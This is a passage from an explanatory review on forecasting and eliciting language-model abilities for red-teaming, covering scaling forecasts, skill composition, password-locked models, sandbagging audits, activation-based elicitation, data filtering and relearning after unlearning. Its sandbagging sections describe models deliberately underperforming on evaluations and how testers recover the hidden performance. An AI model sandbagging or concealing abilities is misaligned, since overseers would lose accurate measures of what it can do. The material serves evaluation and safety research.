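The team fitted the curves to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the actual loss. Reducing the loss by 0.1 nats means that the model gives the right token about 10 per cent more probability on average. The forecasts worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training computation on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 3.9 times ahead on the GSM8K maths problems, but only 2.3 and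 1.9 times ahead on the other two, which tested grammar and common sense. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted a result for GPT-4 from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but on a task where weaker models already had some success.

The smallest useful sets of fine-tuning data often contained only a few hundred examples. The repurposing hypothesis predicts that an ability can appear after so little training, but Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out something already there. They also suspect that the method may work less well on tasks that combine many skills, where knowing the parts would be most valuable.

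#### A few underlying factors

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this to forecast scores. They collected the results of 77 base models on eight standard benchmarks and looked for a few weighted combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. The first combination, which is close to general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. The first three accounted for about 97 per cent. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on these factors, its error rate on a new task follows

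log [error / (1 − error)] ≈ α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

The researchers fitted this equation to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. They also published their predictions and later checked them against 20 newly released models. The predictions held up on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and were much better than predictions based on training computation. With so many models to plot, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. In a separate test, the method used data from weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent.

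These factors are summaries of test scores, and nobody has shown that they correspond to parts of a network. The 97 per cent figure applies only to the eight benchmarks in the study. An ability unlike those the benchmarks test could depend on something the three factors leave out.

Later work mostly simplifies the idea. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six methods. The best one used a model's release date to predict the first factor, then used that factor to predict the benchmark score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many benchmarks on one scale and found that estimated capability rose roughly linearly over time. Such trends can give early warning that models are improving in general, but not that they are about to gain a particular new ability.

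Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get more detail by giving a model an expert's solution and recording, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict much of the solution. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B and predicted its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their typical error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they extrapolated from loss and 5.5 when they extrapolated from the amount of computation. But on one benchmark their forecast was 6.9 points off, while the forecast from computation was almost exactly right. The benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and all the forecasts were for one training run.

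### Naming the ability first

All these methods require someone to name the ability in advance. Snell's needs training examples of it, Patel's needs worked solutions, and Ruan's needs scores from models that can already do it a little. Qu's protocol for testing separate steps also starts from correct solutions to a known task. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) requires less, because a language model predicts scores from a written description of the test, but someone still has to think of the test and describe it. The best model, GPT-5, was wrong by nearly 15 percentage points on average, although it ranked scores more reliably.

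A list of parts doesn't solve this problem, because there are too many ways to combine them. If a model has n skills and a new ability uses k different ones in a particular order, the number of possible combinations is

n! / (n − k)!

Ten skills can be arranged in sequences of four in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways, which researchers could test. A hundred skills give about 94 million sequences, and a thousand about 994 billion. The real number is larger, since an ability may use the same skill twice or several skills in parallel.

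Most of these combinations would be useless, but no one has a reliable rule for discarding them without testing them. Random sampling doesn't help much either. If researchers tested 300 random combinations of four skills from a hundred and found nothing of interest, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all combinations are interesting, which would still allow for more than 900,000.

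The count also requires someone to list the skills, but a model may divide up tasks differently from a person, as Kisako and colleagues found with sums and sentences. Even a correct list would predict too many capabilities, since models often have every skill a task needs and still fail to combine them.

Forecasters have far less to check when they start with a particular ability. Someone worried about a specific four-step task can check four skills and the connections between them, instead of 94 million combinations. But this approach covers only abilities that somebody has already imagined.

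## How should red-teamers test for abilities that a model could assemble?

A red-team test of what a model does today can miss what it could do after a small change. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. Its successor, released three months later, solved 81 per cent. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their post-training. If so, a red-teamer who measured K3 accurately in July could still have badly underestimated what the same base would soon be able to do.

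A model can gain a new use without any further training. Elsayed and colleagues showed this with harmless tasks in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They took a network trained to name objects in photographs, placed a small picture of white squares inside a larger pattern and gave it the combined image. They also gave the network's labels new meanings, so that "tench" stood for one square and "goldfish" for two. With the right pattern, the network counted the squares. If F is the unchanged network and G is the new task, the aim is to find an input transformation h(in) such that

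h(out)(F(h(in)(x))) ≈ G(x)

where h(out) translates the labels.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) notes that early attempts at reprogramming usually failed on untrained networks, which suggested that the method relied on something learned in training. However, *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) made reprogramming work on untrained networks by choosing suitable starting values for some layers. Successful reprogramming therefore shows that a network's training task is a poor guide to everything it can do, but doesn't prove that the network has reused a learned circuit.

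### Hidden abilities and missing connections

A model that fails a test may still have the whole ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model "exhibits" an ability if it performs the task well, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it could not include a French dictionary, because that would supply part of the ability.

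Refusals can hide an ability, because a model that declines a task fails the test whether or not it could have done the task.

Alternatively, a model may be able to do every step but not combine them, as in Qu's experiment with F and G. Better prompts may not reveal the combined ability, because the model doesn't have it yet.

Who could exploit an ability also depends on whether it is hidden or must be assembled from separate skills. Any user who finds the right prompt can use a hidden ability. Joining separate skills usually takes further training, which the developer or anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do. But a user can sometimes join the skills outside the model, with a program that passes the result of each step to the next.

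### How much can elicitation recover?

Testers usually can't tell how much of a model's ability their methods have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked performance in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large improvement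 after one example is good evidence that the model already had the ability.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama-7B did better than Llama-7B itself, but often fell well short of their own performance with the password. This is a problem when the model being tested is better at the task than the available demonstrators. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it worked well only when the model's visible answers were right often enough to reward.

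These hidden abilities may also be unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with number functions, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data when the model had learned to hide it from the start of training as when it had learned to hide it later.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could find models that sandbag, meaning that they underperform on evaluations despite having the ability. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify the sandbaggers. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. However, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, while demonstrations from other tests did not. Honest models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement did not prove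 that a model had been sandbagging.

Testers can also try to elicit abilities by changing a model's activations. An earlier comparison by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues had found that fine-tuning worked and adding a steering vector did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tried a different operation. Let v be a direction of length 1 that separates a model's honest activations from its sandbagging ones, and let t be the average position of the honest activations along it. The method replaces each activation h with

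h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

This method sets the activation's position along v to the honest value, whereas ordinary steering shifts it by a fixed amount. On multiple-choice questions, it recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the weights failed to recover the hidden performance in any of them. In one model that the researchers examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the position was about 60 per cent of the way to the honest value and then rose sharply, which helps explain why smaller changes fail.

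The method needs examples of the model answering honestly, which the researchers got here by using the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) argues that a tester who knows the password doesn't need to elicit anything. Its rough substitute for those examples is to write the beginning of the model's answer, which partly recovers the ability. Le and colleagues' method also failed on models trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on chosen material.

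All these experiments concern abilities that the models already had in full. They don't show that one demonstration would be enough to join separate skills.

### A procedure for finding abilities within reach

The following procedure extends Qu's measurements. As a harmless example, suppose a model has to read a Welsh recipe for four people and work out the cost of buying enough flour for ten. The recipe uses 300 grams of flour, so ten people need 750 grams. Flour comes in 500-gram bags at £1.15 each, so the answer is £2.30 for two bags. The model gets only 5 per cent of such problems right, even with good prompts and one demonstration. The scores in this example are invented.

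1. Split the task into steps. Here the model must find the amount of flour, scale it up to 750 grams, work out that this takes two bags, and calculate the price. Red-teamers can check the list by having a program or a stronger model follow it. Right answers show that these steps are enough, although the model might use others. Wrong answers mean that the list needs correcting before the other tests can be trusted.

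2. Test each step alone, giving the model the right input and telling it what to do. If it scores 98 per cent on each of the four steps, perfect joining would give about 0.98⁴, or 92 per cent, on the whole task. High scores therefore show that the parts exist and that something else is causing most of the failures. A low score suggests that the model needs to learn a step, but red-teamers should first try other wordings, because some of Qu's models used an operation in full solutions that they couldn't perform on request. Even no successes in n independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Where researchers know the circuit for a step, low circuit loading is a further sign that the model will fail.

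3. Supply the results of the first few steps and measure how often the model completes the rest. Suppose it succeeds 8 per cent of the time when given the 300 grams, and 95 per cent of the time when given the 750 grams. It evidently can't go from finding the amount to scaling it, although it can scale an amount when told to. A jump like this points to a missing connection. A gradual rise would point to unreliable steps instead. If success stayed low throughout, the model might be failing at the last step, or might be unable to use results that it didn't produce itself.

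4. Fine-tune copies of the model on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 worked examples of the whole task, then test them on new recipes. If 100 examples raise success to 85 per cent, the ability is within reach of anyone who can do that much training. If 1,000 examples don't help, the result counts only against this data and training method, since Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach combinations that rejection fine-tuning could not.

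5. Give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that lacks the relevant training, in this case one pretrained without Welsh. If this control stays at 10 per cent, the original model's improvement probably depended on the Welsh it already knew. If the control also reaches 85 per cent, the original model had no useful head start. The fine-tuning may have taught everything necessary, or the task may not require Welsh, for example if flour is always the first ingredient.

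6. Repeat the tests with new problems after each round of post-training. If the model needs less help in the third test or fewer examples in the fourth, the ability is getting closer, even if the score on the whole task hasn't changed. If nothing has changed, that is reassuring only about the version tested.

The number of examples needed in the fourth test can't by itself distinguish a hidden ability from an unassembled one. Qu's models needed about a hundred combinations to start joining two skills, but Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover multiple-choice performance the model already had. The control helps show whether the original model had relevant knowledge, and the tests of separate steps help show whether that knowledge was already connected.

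Running the fourth test on a dangerous ability could produce the model that red-teamers want to prevent. They can use a harmless task with a similar structure, but the result may not apply to the dangerous one. Shin and colleagues' model was much worse at combining commands it had not practised in sequences, so failure on the harmless task would be weak evidence that a model could not do the dangerous one.

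### Removing the source material

The control in the fifth test is expensive because someone has to pretrain it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary data and on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed subject and about as well as the others on unrelated tests.

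The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted relearning for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Those safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. However, the filtered models could still read and use the knowledge they lacked, so they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

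Moonshot had less success with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks. The released model still solved 81 per cent of the exploit tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained with that data.

Timing is one likely reason for the difference. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot built on a base model that may already have learned a lot about security. The kind of ability probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but exploiting software flaws also depends on understanding code, which Moonshot had good reason to preserve.

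The tests also differed. The biology questions mainly required models to remember facts, whereas Moonshot gave its model the software's source code and a hint. Moonshot's test was closer to the one in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant passage, and their filtered models did well on that test. We would therefore expect Moonshot's result if the model assembled much of its hacking ability from general coding skills. But a base model that had learned to hack directly from security text could produce the same result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to filter out security text throughout pretraining and keep the rest of the code.

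Moonshot's figures also cover only the model as released, so they don't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points. O'Brien and colleagues did measure recovery, but they note that 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker. They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

### Relearning after unlearning

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, but the knowledge often seems to remain. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few of the removed examples, or on related ones, fully restored the knowledge. Fine-tuning on biology also restored knowledge of computer security, and vice versa. Biology texts could hardly have taught the model computer security, so the unlearning must have suppressed that knowledge without erasing it.

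Unrelated examples did not restore the knowledge in that study. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that harmless data can restore removed content, and attributes this to syntax. A developer could therefore restore an ability by accident. The paper judges whether unlearning succeeded by comparison with a model retrained without the removed data, the same kind of control as in the fifth test.

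A model may fail to relearn a removed subject because unlearning damaged the model as a whole. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through different unlearning methods. Two versions regained about 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the removed subjects. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour. Red-teamers should therefore check unrelated abilities before they take a failure to relearn as evidence that unlearning worked.

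Newer unlearning methods may make removed abilities harder to relearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that its method allowed less relearning than a comparison method when both started from the same level of forgetting. However, *BLADE* (2026) found that its own method and another recent one worked less well after fine-tuning on the removed data.

### Safety margins between tests

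AI companies' safety frameworks specify abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Since models can improve after a test, the frameworks need some safety margin. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat tests after every sixfold increase in effective computation (which also counts better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

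A margin based only on computation would miss the changes that matter most here. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples uses negligible computation compared with pretraining, yet it was enough to get Qu's models to start combining skills. Time limits catch some of these changes, but Kimi's exploit score more than doubled in about three months. Also requiring new tests after any substantial post-training would be safer.

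Companies have also acted before a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues cite three examples from 2025. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that revisions to Gemini 2.5 Pro over the following months might reach a critical level.

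Another way to allow for later gains is to base decisions on a model's score after light fine-tuning. Le and colleagues cite an argument that changing a model's weights or activations gives an upper estimate of its abilities. This estimate is more cautious than one based on prompts alone, but it isn't a true maximum. O'Brien and colleagues note that their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, because someone else may find a better attack.

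### Searching for abilities nobody has listed

The procedure starts with a task that someone has already thought of. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a way to widen the search, in which a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model and assesses its answers. When GPT-4o was the subject, it solved a 17-clue logic puzzle but failed to perform three arithmetic operations in sequence. In large surveys, people judged most of the generated tasks valid and tended to agree with the automated scores.

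This method looks for things a model can or can't do now. Some of the failures it finds could also suggest abilities that the model could assemble. GPT-4o can presumably do each of the three arithmetic operations alone, so its failure on the sequence may come from missing connections. A scientist model could search for tasks where the subject model succeeds at every step but fails overall, and red-teamers could then run the later tests on the worrying ones. Finding none would still prove little, because the scientist model may never propose the task that matters.
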